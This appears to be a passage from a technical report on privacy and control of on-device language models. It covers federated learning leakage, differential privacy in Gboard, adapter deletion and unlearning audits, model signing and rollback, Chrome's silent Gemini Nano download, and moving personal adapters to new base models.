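Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, found that models leaked training data without any tampering. They simulated four organisations that trained Llama models on the Enron emails over 60 rounds and used each record only once. The attacker gave the model the first 80% of an email and compared the ending it generated with the real one. In the last ten rounds, the 1-billion-weight model reproduced the ending almost perfectly for 1% of emails, and the 13-billion-weight model did so for 2%. The 8-billion-weight model recovered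 44 of the 118 personal details, such as names, dates and phone numbers, in the 30% of emails it reconstructed best.

Guo and colleagues also had the attacker compare the shared model before and after each round and favour the words whose probability had risen. This increased leakage from the 8-billion-weight model by 13.4%. The method works like contrastive decoding, but with the previous round's model in place of the base model.

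Every defence tested made the models learn less well. With LoRA, the models with 1 and 3 billion weights leaked little but barely learned from the data, while the largest model began leaking soon after training started. Adding noise and penalising models for moving too far from the original both reduced leakage but worsened the fit. These results are a poor guide to how much noise would worsen the fit in a system with thousands of phones, because four participants are far too few to conceal any one participant's contribution.

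### Secure aggregation and Google's keyboard

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of many updates without access to any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have updates of 5, 3 and 7. Ann and Ben agree on 20, Ben and Cara on 50, and Ann and Cara on 10. Ann sends 5 + 20 + 10 = 35, Ben sends 3 − 20 + 50 = 33, and Cara sends 7 − 50 − 10 = −53. The server adds these and gets 15, the correct total, but none of the three numbers reveals an update.

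If Cara's phone loses its connection, the random numbers no longer cancel out, so practical versions need extra steps to recover. Gascón and Raykova write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that Google's two earlier versions saw limited use because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages. In the new version, each phone sends a single encrypted message, and small committees of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. The server runs this process in a TEE, so an attacker would have to defeat both the encryption and the hardware. Google is using the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work, and has not announced using it to train models.

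Secure aggregation hides each phone's update from the server, but publishing the combined result can still leak private information. Rashid and colleagues' attacker did not need to see any individual updates, because the shared model revealed enough. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the combined result.

Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses both methods, but not for every model. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) published privacy parameters for more than 30 models that predict the next word. All give user-level protection with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, and their ε values range from 0.994 to 13.69. Xu and Zhang named only two models that also used secure aggregation, one for English in the United States and one for Spanish in Spain.

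The strongest guarantee depended on a large population. For Portuguese in Brazil, more than 12,000 phones took part in each round, compared with the usual 6,500 or so, and each phone could contribute at most twice in 2,000 rounds over 14 days. In Spain, which has fewer users, a better way of adding noise reduced ε from 5.37 to 3.42 without adding phones.

Xu and Zhang call ε = 1 strong and ε = 10 reasonable. Calling ε = 10 reasonable is hard to justify from the inequality that defines ε alone, since that value would allow an observer to go from even odds to near certainty. Experiments that tried to attack such models give better support, because they suggested that the models leak less than the worst case. The published values also apply to one model at a time, so the privacy losses add up if the same person's phone helps to train several.

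By July 2025, every Gboard model in use that was trained on user data had been trained using federated learning with differential privacy, according to Xu and Zhang (2025) in *Synthetic and federated*. Google had replaced the older models that used federated learning alone. Users still had to trust Google's server to add the noise needed for differential privacy and to handle their updates properly. *Federated Learning in Practice* proposes running that server in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

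Training a large language model across phones strains the current system, so Google fine-tunes Gboard's proofreading model on synthetic text from another language model. A small model trained with differential privacy on users' typing helps select the synthetic text most like what people type. The proofreading model therefore benefits from users' data without being trained on their messages.

### Personalisation without a full adapter

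The phone can also keep personal data in an ordinary local index. When the user makes a request, the phone searches the index for relevant records and adds them to the prompt. The user can delete a record without retraining the model, and the model can't use that record for the next request. However, any thief who copies the index can read it, as with SPRInG's store of past records.

Another option is to keep the personal part of the model small and removable. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) gives each user a folder of 2 to 5 MB. It contains a small personal adapter, preferences for choosing among shared specialist adapters, and steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's intermediate results to change its style. The shared weights are never trained on the user's data, so deleting the folder removes the user's influence on the model.

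It is unclear how much this reduces quality. Schneider and colleagues call the personalisation "deliberately moderate" and measured it mainly by checking how much the answers changed and counting keywords. They invented four users for the test, each with a different field of interest. They also note that the folder is a convenient target, because a thief could load it into another copy of an open base model.

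In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) reduce the part trained for each user to eight numbers, or 16 bytes, compared with 4.19 million in the private adapters they tested. Their system, LINEUP, trains a bank of 32 small adapters on many people's data. For each request, it uses the user's history to pick promising adapters, then combines four of them to suit the question. The eight numbers make a final correction for that user.

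| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories, accuracy | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings, average error (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Titles for scholarly papers, word overlap | 0.413 | 0.444 | 0.466 | 0.494 |

Retrieval scored nearly seven points lower than a private adapter on film tags but higher on news categories. LINEUP did best on all six tasks in the study, but its eight numbers contribute little. Without them, accuracy on film tags was still 63.4%, but it fell to 49.7% when the researchers also replaced the choice based on the user's history with a random one. Most of the personalisation therefore comes from the history, which has to stay available and needs as much protection as an index. The people whose data trained the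 shared bank cannot remove that data by deleting a file.

The gap between retrieval and adapters shrinks further when retrieval is better. *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion weights on six similar tasks and averaged the scores on a scale where 1 is best. The model scored 0.379 without personalisation, 0.423 with one retrieved record in the prompt, and 0.454 with a short summary of the user's history as well. Adding a private adapter to both raised the score only to 0.464. A company that cares about deletion could reasonably give up that gain of 0.01, although these scores may understate an adapter's value for learning someone's writing style.

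PRISP scored 0.472. It uses a hypernetwork to generate an adapter from a description of the task, then trains part of that adapter on the user's records. Unlike some rival methods, it does not save effort by reusing other people's adapters, which risks exposing those people's data. It still leaves a personal adapter on the phone that has to be protected and deleted.

### What counts as deletion

Deleting a record from a model is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the record. The new weights need not match those of any particular retrained model, because training involves chance. Approximate deletion allows these probabilities to differ slightly, and researchers often limit the difference with the kind of inequality used in differential privacy.

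Deleting a separate adapter meets the exact standard for everything the adapter learned. The base model stayed frozen during training, so deleting the adapter leaves the phone with the original base model. This assumes that nobody also trained the base model on the user's data. In Geyko and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model was first trained on a server using many people's records, and deleting a personal adapter would not remove the effects of that training.

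Schneider and colleagues check deletion by switching off the user's folder and comparing the model's answers with saved answers from the unpersonalised model. The answers passed in 82% of cases for one base model and 89% for the other. The weights were the same on both sides, so the remaining cases reflect chance differences between answers, not failed deletion. The pass rate depends mostly on how much difference the test tolerates: a stricter threshold gave 24% and 17%, and a looser one gave 97% and 99%. The check might catch a software fault, such as an adapter that stays in memory, but the real evidence of deletion is that the user's data was stored only in that folder.

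Deleting the adapter file is not enough in four common situations:

- **Someone has merged it into the base.** The phone must restore the original base weights or subtract the adapter's contribution exactly. Rounding makes subtraction imprecise, and it no longer works if anyone has trained the merged model further.
- **A backup contains a copy.** The phone could restore the adapter months later. One remedy is to encrypt each adapter with its own key and destroy every copy of the key, which makes the backups useless too.
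- **The phone has sent the adapter or its updates to a server.** In federated learning, the server has already averaged the updates into a shared model and sent it to other phones, and each later round has built on the result.
- **A newer model has learned from it.** If the phone used the old adapter's answers to train a replacement, the replacement may have learned the same information.

### Approximate unlearning and its tests

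Exact deletion of a record from a shared model usually means retraining the model without it. This takes too much computation to do for every request, even where people have a legal right to erasure. Approximate unlearning is meant to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model. A developer might train the model to predict the unwanted records badly, train it further on the remaining data in the hope that it forgets the unwanted records, or shrink the weights that matter most to them.

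Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, describe membership inference as one of the most common tests of whether unlearning has worked, but warn of pitfalls in how researchers use it. One danger is that unlearning can raise the loss on a deleted message too far. Suppose a message has a loss of 4.1 under the base model, 2.9 after fine-tuning and 4.0 under a model retrained without it. If unlearning raises the loss to 7.5, a test that checks only for low losses will count this as a success. But an attacker who knows that such a message should have a loss of about 4 can tell that someone tried to erase it.

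A more direct test compares the adjusted model with one that the developer has retrained without the record. According to *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), a simple comparison rejects even models that never had access to the record, because two models trained from scratch on the same data can behave differently if they processed it in batches of different sizes. Google's new test instead checks whether the adjusted model is closer to the retrained model or to the original.

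Retrained models passed this test. The only approximate method that passed was training the model on the unwanted records with random labels. Further training on the remaining data failed, as did removing weights (pruning) and Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights most closely tied to the unwanted data. Ribero's team used simplified versions of these methods, so the results do not show which would work best in practice. Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, adds that nobody has yet validated the test on large language models. A model could also pass by being only slightly closer to the retrained one, and still retain much of the record.

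An auditor needs a retrained model to run this test. For a large shared model, a company might retrain once to evaluate a method it plans to use many times. But once a phone has retrained a personal adapter for the test, it might as well use that adapter. Training on a short history took only minutes on Geyko and colleagues' iPhone, so approximate unlearning would often save little time.

### Forgetting one conversation

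Suppose a user asks their phone to forget a conversation with a lawyer, which makes up 12 of the roughly 400 messages in their history. The phone can delete the messages and their index entries immediately, but it must also replace any summary of the user's history that drew on them.

Removing the conversation from the adapter is harder because the adapter combines all 400 messages. If the phone trained it with differential privacy at ε = 0.5 per message, the 12 messages together have an ε of 6, which would still let an observer go from even odds to 99.8% confidence that the conversation was in the training data. The safest course is to delete the whole adapter immediately and use the base model with retrieval until the phone has trained a new adapter on the remaining messages. Geyko and colleagues' iPhone needed less than two hours for a history of about this length, so the phone could do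 this overnight while plugged in. If the phone had saved the adapter from just before the conversation, it could restart training from that version, but each saved version is another copy to protect.

The phone should also search other messages and notes for related information. The user may have quoted the lawyer to a sister or put the appointment in a note, and a new adapter would learn from those too. The phone could search for the lawyer's name and show the user the results, but it could not reliably identify alone which messages relate to the legal matter.

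Old copies of the adapter become more revealing after the deletion, because someone with last week's backup and the new adapter could compare them, much as Guo and colleagues compared successive shared models. The differences might point to the conversation the user wanted to hide. The phone therefore has to deal with backups at the same time as the adapter.

If the phone had already used the conversation in federated learning, the user could not withdraw that contribution. Ignoring δ, under Gboard's strongest guarantee (ε = 0.994) the user's data can make any given outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, so the shared model is already close to one trained without that user. Under the weakest (ε = 13.69), the limit is about 880,000 times, and the user would have to rely on the model having learned little from them in practice.

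## Who decides which model a device holds

Deleting a model file achieves little if the browser or operating system downloads it again. Control of updates consists of four separate powers: to install a model on a device that has none, to replace it with another version, to refuse either change, and to return to an earlier version after an update. Someone who can refuse updates may still be unable to undo one, because returning requires a copy of the old weights and a device that allows them to be reinstalled.

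### What a signature proves

Before a device installs an update, it needs to verify that the file came from the developer and that nobody changed it on the way. The developer calculates the file's hash, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. The developer then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature and sends it with the file. The device calculates the hash of the file it received and checks it against the signature, using a public key that it already holds. The public key cannot make signatures, so an attacker who alters the file cannot sign the altered version.

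A signature check works however the file travels. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, an article by privacy researcher Alexander Hanff, describes how Google's updater fetched a 7 MB control file for Chrome's model over an unencrypted connection. Someone on the network could have watched the download, but the signature inside the package would have exposed any change.

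A model's weights usually come with separate files, including configuration settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments the model reads. An attacker could change the model's behaviour by altering these files without touching the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore built its Model Signing standard around a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. One signature covers the whole manifest, so the check fails if anyone changes a listed file.

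OpenSSF also provides software that signs and checks models of any format or size. Developers can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, a public signing service. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls the Sigstore option "keyless" because developers prove who they are by logging in to an account instead of managing a long-term key. Sigstore records each signature in a public log.

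NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them. A signature helps only if the recipient checks it, and Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer on the project, advises people to "verify it every time you use it". The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance on signing (2026) also covers both producers and consumers of models. A browser can check its own model automatically, but someone who downloads an open model to a laptop may have to run the check themselves. If they then round the weights to 4 bits, the original signature does not cover the new file.

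A valid signature shows that whoever controls the key approved these exact files, but not how the model behaves. If a developer trained a model on customers' records by mistake, or on poisoned data, the signature would still be valid. HiddenLayer, a security company, lists tampering, unauthorised changes and supply-chain attacks as the risks that the standard reduces, but not developers' own mistakes.

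An expert can compare the old and new code of ordinary software to see what changed, but a model's weights can't be read this way. Google says the weights can differ so much between versions that Chrome downloads the whole model every time instead of only the changes. A user could ask both versions the same questions, or use a method such as diff mining to find topics on which they differ. But few people will have saved the old version before an automatic update.

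### Why devices reject older versions

A model's signature normally stays valid after the developer finds a fault in the model. If version 7 has a dangerous fault that version 8 fixes, an attacker who can interfere with the update could send the device the genuine version 7, which would pass the signature check.

Rollback protection prevents a device from returning to an older model. The signed manifest includes a version number, and the device records the highest number it has accepted, ideally in storage that the ordinary operating system cannot rewrite. The device then rejects any manifest with a lower number, even if its signature is valid.

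A device that blocks older versions cannot distinguish an attacker installing version 7 from an owner who prefers it, because both present the same genuine file. It rejects the file in either case. The vendor can get around this rule by signing the old weights again as version 9, but the owner has no signing key and cannot. A vendor could give owners more choice by raising the minimum version only after a dangerous fault and letting them move freely between versions at or above it.

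Chrome does not let users return to an older version of its built-in model, whatever the reason for the update. Ellis (2025), in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, asked in a Google discussion group whether people could install an older model. Thomas Steiner, a developer relations engineer at Google, replied that "there's no way to continue using an older model version". Ellis had pointed out that some web pages still work with a version of TensorFlow.js, a machine-learning library, that is about five years old. Those pages specify the version they want, but a page that uses Chrome's built-in model cannot find out which version it has because Google deliberately hides the version number from web pages.

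### The dispute over Gemini Nano in Chrome

On 23 April 2026 Hanff created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated privacy audit. A program opened websites and waited five minutes on each, and no person touched the keyboard or mouse. By 29 April the profile contained about 4 GB of Gemini Nano weights. The Mac's log of file changes showed that Chrome created the model's folder on 24 April and moved the finished model into it 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome's internal records listed the same model version and four smaller models that arrived with it. Hanff identifies these as models for checking text for safety and routing prompts.

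Hanff published this in early May and added that Chrome downloads the file again if the user deletes it. He based the added claim on other people's reports from Windows. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* gives a first-hand account from a Mac, where the file came back several minutes after deletion. The reporter did not find the file on a second Mac or on a colleague's laptop.

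Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model powers scam detection and functions for web developers without sending users' data to the cloud. It said Chrome removes the model when a device runs low on resources. Google also said that in February 2026 it began rolling out a setting to remove the model, after which Chrome would no longer download or update it. Shah (2026) reported in *Google defends 4GB background AI downloads amid privacy backlash* that Parisa Tabriz, the head of Chrome, also defended on-device AI as vital to the browser's security.

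By August, Google had changed its help page. According to Android Authority, Google now says there that Chrome will download the models only if the computer is fast enough and has about 20 GB of free space and an unmetered connection. Google also warns that deleting the files by hand does not prevent later downloads, and that users can prevent them by switching off "On-device AI" in the settings.

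The accounts agree that Chrome downloads a file of about 4 GB without asking first, and that the file can return after the user deletes it. The practice is not new. Ars Technica's *Chrome's 4GB AI model isn't new* (2026) says that Google had changed nothing but had explained the download poorly, and Hanff himself mentions forum reports more than a year old.

The two sides disagree about whether users could refuse. ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection* described the setting while it was still in Canary, Chrome's experimental version, so Google did not invent it in response to Hanff. Google's statement that a rollout had begun was probably true, but many people still did not have the setting in May. 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026) found it on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same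 version of Chrome. Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) told readers without it to disable two experimental options and then delete the folder, and warned that a later Chrome update might undo this.

Engadget suggested that Hanff had overlooked the setting. In a reply on That Privacy Guy, he insisted that Chrome had revealed it only after installing the model. His evidence shows that one switch on Google's side turned on both the background download and the settings page. The two could have appeared together, so the evidence does not establish the order he claims. His argument is stronger when he says that a setting nobody has pointed out to users is a poor substitute for asking them.

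It is also unclear what started the download. Hanff attributes it to Google's switch for background downloads. According to Google's developer page, the download normally starts when a web page first calls a function that needs the model. In a new profile with scam detection active, it can start when a page merely checks whether the model is available. Hanff's program was loading websites in a new profile, so one of those sites may have triggered the download.

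Hanff wants Chrome to ask before the first download, or to wait to download the model until the user tries a feature that needs it. He also wants Chrome to list each model with its size and purpose, and not to download a model again after the user deletes it. Waiting for first use would suit a writing aid but not scam detection, which is most valuable to people who would never think to turn it on. A prompt that mentioned scam detection would at least let them decide.

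### Windows and openly published models

Microsoft delivers its Phi Silica model in much the same way, with less public argument. Windows Update automatically installed the release described in Microsoft's *KB5072642* (2025) on Copilot+ PCs with Intel processors, and two months later replaced it with the release Microsoft (2026) announced in January. The two notices describe the model in identical words, and neither lists what changed or explains how to decline the update or return to the previous version. Windows records the model's version in its update history, which is easier to find than the internal diagnostics page where Chrome shows the version of its own model.

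Openly published weights are at the other extreme, because whoever manages the file decides when to replace it. Someone who downloads Gemma to a laptop keeps the same version until they choose to change it, and they can return to it later if they save a copy. Google can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. If an app maker includes Gemma in an app, however, the app's next update can replace the model.

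| Model | Who installs it | Who replaces it | Can the user refuse an update? | Can the user return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Chrome, without a prompt | Google, through a check when the browser starts | Only by switching off on-device AI, which removes the model | No |
| Phi Silica on a Copilot+ PC | Windows, automatically | Microsoft, through Windows Update | The release notices give no way | The release notices give no way |
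| An open model the user downloads | The user | The user | Yes | Yes, with a saved copy |

Chrome users can refuse a new version of Gemini Nano only by giving up the model entirely, along with every feature that depends on it.

### The argument for vendor control

The usual argument for automatic updates is that developers discover some of a model's faults only after release, and that most users will not install the fixes themselves.

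The first two premises are well supported. Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Contrastive decoding diffing, for example, dates from 2026, when many adapters were already in use.

The third premise depends on people's habits. The Chrome case gives it some support, because many people did not know they had the model and so would not have updated it themselves. But they did not know because Chrome installed it silently. To that extent, vendor control caused their failure to manage the model, so that failure is a poor argument for giving vendors more control.

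Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the new version is better for the user than the old one. A software patch can often correct a few lines and leave the rest alone, but new weights may fix a fault and also change the model's answers on unrelated subjects, or make it refuse requests it used to handle. Chrome switches to the new model without restarting, so a web app might start behaving differently partway through the day. Its developer cannot see the model's version from the app and may waste days looking for a mistake in their own code.

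The argument also justifies only replacing a model, not installing one, because a computer without Gemini Nano has none of its faults. Google needs a separate reason to install it, and scam detection is a better one than features the user has never opened.

Automatic updates create a further risk. Anyone who steals the vendor's signing key and gains access to the update system, or who can force the vendor to sign a different model, could replace the model on every device that trusts the key. Vendors can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve each release and by sending it to a small share of devices first. They can also have devices reject any version that is not in a public log. This would make it hard to send one person a special version without leaving a trace, though the log entry would not show what that version does.

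Updates also use bandwidth and energy. Hanff estimated that delivering 4 GB once to between 100 million and 1 billion computers would emit 6,000 to 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The number of computers is a guess, since Google does not publish it, and the emissions per computer are only about 0.06 kg. But Chrome downloads the full model for every update, so the emissions recur. Hanff also worried about people with capped data plans, though the requirement for an unmetered connection should partly address this.

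### The argument for user control

People who want users to control updates can argue that users own their devices, know best whether the model still does what they need, and bear the consequences of keeping an old one.

Ownership gives a private user a strong claim to refuse a 4 GB file. On a work laptop the same argument favours the employer.

Users can judge some effects of an update but not others. Someone who drafts letters with a model every day will notice if an update makes it worse, probably sooner than the vendor will. They are much less likely to notice that an attacker could extract a customer's name from it. They could rely on others to judge, such as an employer's IT department or an independent group that tests each version. But they can follow advice to keep the old version only if the device allows it.

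The premise about consequences is the weakest, since a faulty model can harm people who do not own the device. If an adapter contains traces of customers' records, those customers have reason to want it removed from every phone, even if the phone's owner wants to keep it. Forced updates protect those customers only partly, because they do not reach copies that an attacker has already made. They work better when a faulty model misleads its user, for example by failing to detect a scam.

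The case for overriding the user is strongest when a fault harms other people and an update can still stop it. When the harm falls mainly on the user, it seems enough to give a clear warning and let them choose, even if they stay on the old version for a while. Vendors could make this easier by putting fixes in smaller files. Chrome can already update an adapter without replacing the base model, and if its safety models can also change separately, Google could fix some faults without touching the main model. Users who preferred the old model could then keep it without keeping those faults.

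### Recalling an adapter from a million devices

Suppose an app maker discovers that its adapter for answering health questions sometimes recommends dangerous doses of a common painkiller. The adapter is on a million devices, of which 900,000 are unmodified and regularly online, 80,000 are offline for long periods, and 20,000 belong to people who have modified the system or the app.

The quickest remedy is to withdraw the adapter and let the app use the base model, or switch the feature off, until a corrected version is ready. Sending a replacement to the 900,000 connected devices takes 144 terabytes of data if the adapter is a separate 160 MB file, about the size of one of Apple's. If the developer merged the adapter into a 4 GB model, sending the replacement takes 3.6 petabytes, 25 times as much.

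With automatic updates, the app maker can reach most of the connected devices quickly. Chrome checks for new adapters every day but checks for new base models only when the browser starts. Under a similar arrangement, a fault in a merged model could last as long as someone left the browser open. The offline devices keep giving dangerous advice until they reconnect. The app maker cannot reliably reach the modified devices, because their owners may have blocked updates or removed the signature check.

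If users decide, the app maker can only publish a warning and a corrected file. If 30% of the people with connected devices install the corrected file in the first month, 270,000 devices would be safe and 630,000 would not. Some owners of modified devices might respond faster than average because they already take an interest in what their devices run.

The app maker has the least influence if it published the adapter openly. It can take the file off its own page, but it has no list of who downloaded it, and others may have posted copies elsewhere. A warning can include the faulty file's hash so that people can check whether they have it. That check will miss any copy that somebody has merged into a base model or rounded to fewer bits, because those files have different hashes.

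| Arrangement | 900,000 connected devices | 80,000 offline devices | 20,000 modified devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Nearly all, within days | After they reconnect | Only where the owner has left updates working |
| User decides | Where the user hears the warning and acts | Where the user hears of it by other means, then reconnects or deletes the file | Where the owner chooses to act |
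| Open publication | As above, but with no list of whom to warn | As above | As above |
| Automatic updates with a 30-day permit | Nearly all, within days | The adapter stops working within 30 days | Only where the owner has left the permit check working |

The permit in the last row is a signed permission that the device must renew online every 30 days to keep using the adapter. It is the only arrangement in the table that stops offline copies without anyone acting on the device. It would also disable a good adapter on a ship or in a remote clinic, where people may have chosen a local model because they have no connection. That may be acceptable for a tool that recommends doses, but it would be unreasonable for one that corrects spelling.

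Even after a successful recall, a user who restores an old backup may bring the faulty adapter back, unless the device checks the version number each time it loads the adapter and not only at installation. The app maker also cannot be sure how many copies remain, since a device that has stopped checking for updates might be offline, broken or deliberately cut off. Replacing the adapter does not correct the advice it has already given, so the app maker would still have to contact the people who asked about the painkiller, if it can identify them.

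## What happens to fine-tuned weights when the base model is replaced

An update that replaces a base model can make every adapter for the old one useless, even if the adapter files don't change. A merged model avoids this problem because it contains its own copy of the base, but it misses any improvements in the new one.

### Why an adapter fits only one base

When a layer receives an input x, the adapter adds BAx to the layer's usual output, Wx. Training fits this correction only to the inputs that the old base model's earlier layers produce. Changing any of those layers can therefore make the correction less accurate, even if W stays the same.

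Suppose a layer receives two numbers about each film, and a personal adapter raises the score for the tag "dark comedy" by twice the first number. The old base represents a comedy as (1, 0) and a war film as (0, 1), so the adapter adds 2 to the comedy's score and nothing to the war film's. If the new base represents the same films as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.9), the adapter adds 1.2 and 1, so it barely distinguishes them. Unlike the new base's own layers, the adapter has not been trained on the new numbers.

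In a refresh, the vendor trains the existing model further. This changes the weights but not the number or shape of the matrices, so the old adapter still loads but works less well. In a new generation, the vendor also changes the architecture, and the old adapter may not load.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases on open models. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24. Three-quarters of the new model's layers use a different kind of attention that lacks some of the matrices the old adapter modified. The vocabulary (the list of word fragments the model can read and write) also grew from about 152,000 entries to 248,000. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini are more alike, and parts of an old adapter fit the newer model. Copying those parts improved accuracy at tagging films by only 0.3 percentage points over using no adapter.

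A refresh can do damage that is harder to notice, because the adapter loads without an error. When the team copied personal adapters across a refresh of Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%. The new combination wrongly answered 23% of the questions that the old one had got right, though it also corrected some earlier mistakes. Copying an adapter was still better than starting again with a general adapter for the task, which scored only 44.5% on the refreshed base.

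### How Apple ended support for adapters

An Apple adapter fits only one version of the base model, so Apple told app makers in its 2025 technical report that they would have to train a new adapter for each version, keep the training data, and repeat their quality and safety checks. Apple called these requirements "steep" and advised app makers to try better prompts first.

Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, a change log for app developers, lists a new on-device model in version 26.4 of its operating systems, in February 2026, and another in version 27, announced that June. The last adapter training toolkit, 26.0.0, works only with version 26. When a developer whose apps used adapters asked on Apple's forum in June whether a toolkit for version 27 was coming, an Apple representative replied in the thread, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, that "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27".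 In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, an Apple engineer called the toolkit "now deprecated" and recommended a new framework, Core AI.

Neither reply gave a reason, but the work involved may have been one. Apple now has two on-device models of different sizes, and an app maker would have needed an adapter for each. Apple still uses adapters for photo-editing features built on an image model that runs on its servers. Because it controls both the adapters and the base model, it can retrain the adapters before it replaces the model.

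App makers can still use Apple's on-device model through prompts and connect it to tools such as a database search. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* also lists a larger model on Apple's servers, available to apps with fewer than 2 million first-time downloads. However, using the larger model means sending the prompt off the device.

The closest replacement for an adapter is a complete model that the app maker fine-tunes and runs through Core AI. Apple's *Meet Core AI* (2026) explains how to convert a model built with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and ship it with an app. Each device then prepares the model for its own hardware and operating system version. The device may have to repeat this step after a system update, but the weights stay the same, so the app maker doesn't have to retrain the model. Apple also provides ready-made versions of open models, including Qwen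 and Mistral, and lets apps run them through the same programming interface as Apple's own models.

The main drawback of shipping a full model instead of an adapter is its size. An app maker who replaces a 160 MB adapter with a 2.6 GB version of Gemma has to deliver about 16 times as much data. If five apps do this, the phone may have to store five large models instead of one large model and five small adapters.

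Apple's decision shows how little control an app maker has over an adapter for someone else's base model. The app maker had the adapter file, the training data and the training program, but could run the adapter only while Apple supplied the matching base model, so the adapter stopped working for users who moved to version 27. The app maker can still use the training data to fine-tune an open model. App makers who train adapters for Microsoft's Phi Silica take the same risk.

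Core AI reduces this dependence because the app maker chooses when to change the model and can take the original weights to another platform. The app maker still needs Apple's software to run the converted version. Prompts also depend on the base model, so Apple tells app makers to test them with each new model and, if necessary, maintain a separate set for each version.

Ramp Labs' *PorTAL* instead proposes learning a task once in a form that does not depend on any one model, then training only a small connecting part for each new base model. Retraining would take less compute, but this would not help on a platform that does not allow adapters to be loaded.

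### Moving a personal adapter to a new base

An app maker can retrain an adapter on a server, but the data for a personal adapter should stay on the phone, and the phone may have deleted some of it. Heirloom uses the old personal model to train the new one, a technique called distillation.

Chen and colleagues tested it on three tasks from a public collection of people's histories: choosing one of 15 tags for a film (19 users), predicting the rating a user gave a product (100 users) and writing headlines in a user's style (10 users). For each task, they first trained a general adapter on other people's data, as a vendor might, and then a personal version for each user.

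For film tags, the transfer has four steps:

1. The old personal model reads up to 128 stored film descriptions, without the user's tags, and the phone records the probability it gives each of the 15 tags.
2. The phone unloads the old base and loads the new one. It may not have enough memory for both, but the recorded probabilities take up only about 4 KB.
3. Starting from the general adapter for the new base, the phone trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities.
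4. The phone replaces the old adapter and deletes the recorded probabilities.

In the third step, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones:

Σ p_old(tag) · log(p_old(tag) / p_new(tag))

The sum covers all 15 tags. Suppose the old model gives a film a 60% chance of "dark comedy" and a 40% chance of "violence". If the new model gives the same chances, the divergence is 0. If it gives 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.31, even though both models would choose "dark comedy". Matching all the probabilities gave 1.8 to 3.3 points higher accuracy than matching only the top tag. It also works when the models have different vocabularies, because they only have to share the list of tags. For headlines, the old model writes a headline and the new one trains on it.

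The table shows accuracy at tagging films for three changes of generation.

| Model | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base with personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New base with general adapter only | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| New base, retrained on films and the user's tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |
| Heirloom, using stored film descriptions | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
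| Heirloom, using film descriptions from public data | 53.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| Heirloom's method, but with a non-personal old model | 43.7% | 43.9% | 43.0% |

Dropping the personal adapter lowered the score by 15.4 points on the smaller Qwen model and 12.1 on the larger one. Heirloom recovered the loss on all three upgrades when it used stored descriptions. Retraining scored slightly higher, but with only 19 users the difference could be due to chance. The same procedure without the old model's personal adapter recovered little or nothing (last row), which shows that the benefit came from that adapter.

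Heirloom did worse when it could use only part of a long history. On product ratings with the larger Qwen model, the old personal model was 73.8% accurate. Heirloom reached 72.9% with 128 of each user's 450 reviews and 74.5% with all of them, compared with 75.1% for retraining. On headlines, Heirloom roughly matched the old model, and retraining beat both.

On a OnePlus 15 phone, a transfer to the 4-billion-weight Qwen model took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery for a user with 83 stored films. Retraining took about 10 minutes and 5% of the battery, because it made two passes over the data instead of eight. Using public film descriptions took about two hours and 60% of the battery, mainly because there were 512 of them. The phone had an external cooling fan, but training took only 9% longer in a test without it. These runs measured time and battery use, while the accuracy figures come from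 larger computers. Results from phones and larger computers mostly agree, as 28 adapters trained on phones gave the same answers as their counterparts on 891 of 919 test items.

### What the new adapter inherits

To retrain the adapter at every upgrade, the phone has to keep the user's labelled history, here each film and the tag the user gave it. The app may have no other reason to keep the tags, and anyone who breaks into the phone could read them. Heirloom lets the phone delete the tags, which Chen and colleagues present as a way to store less personal data. They acknowledge that the adapter remains a privacy risk.

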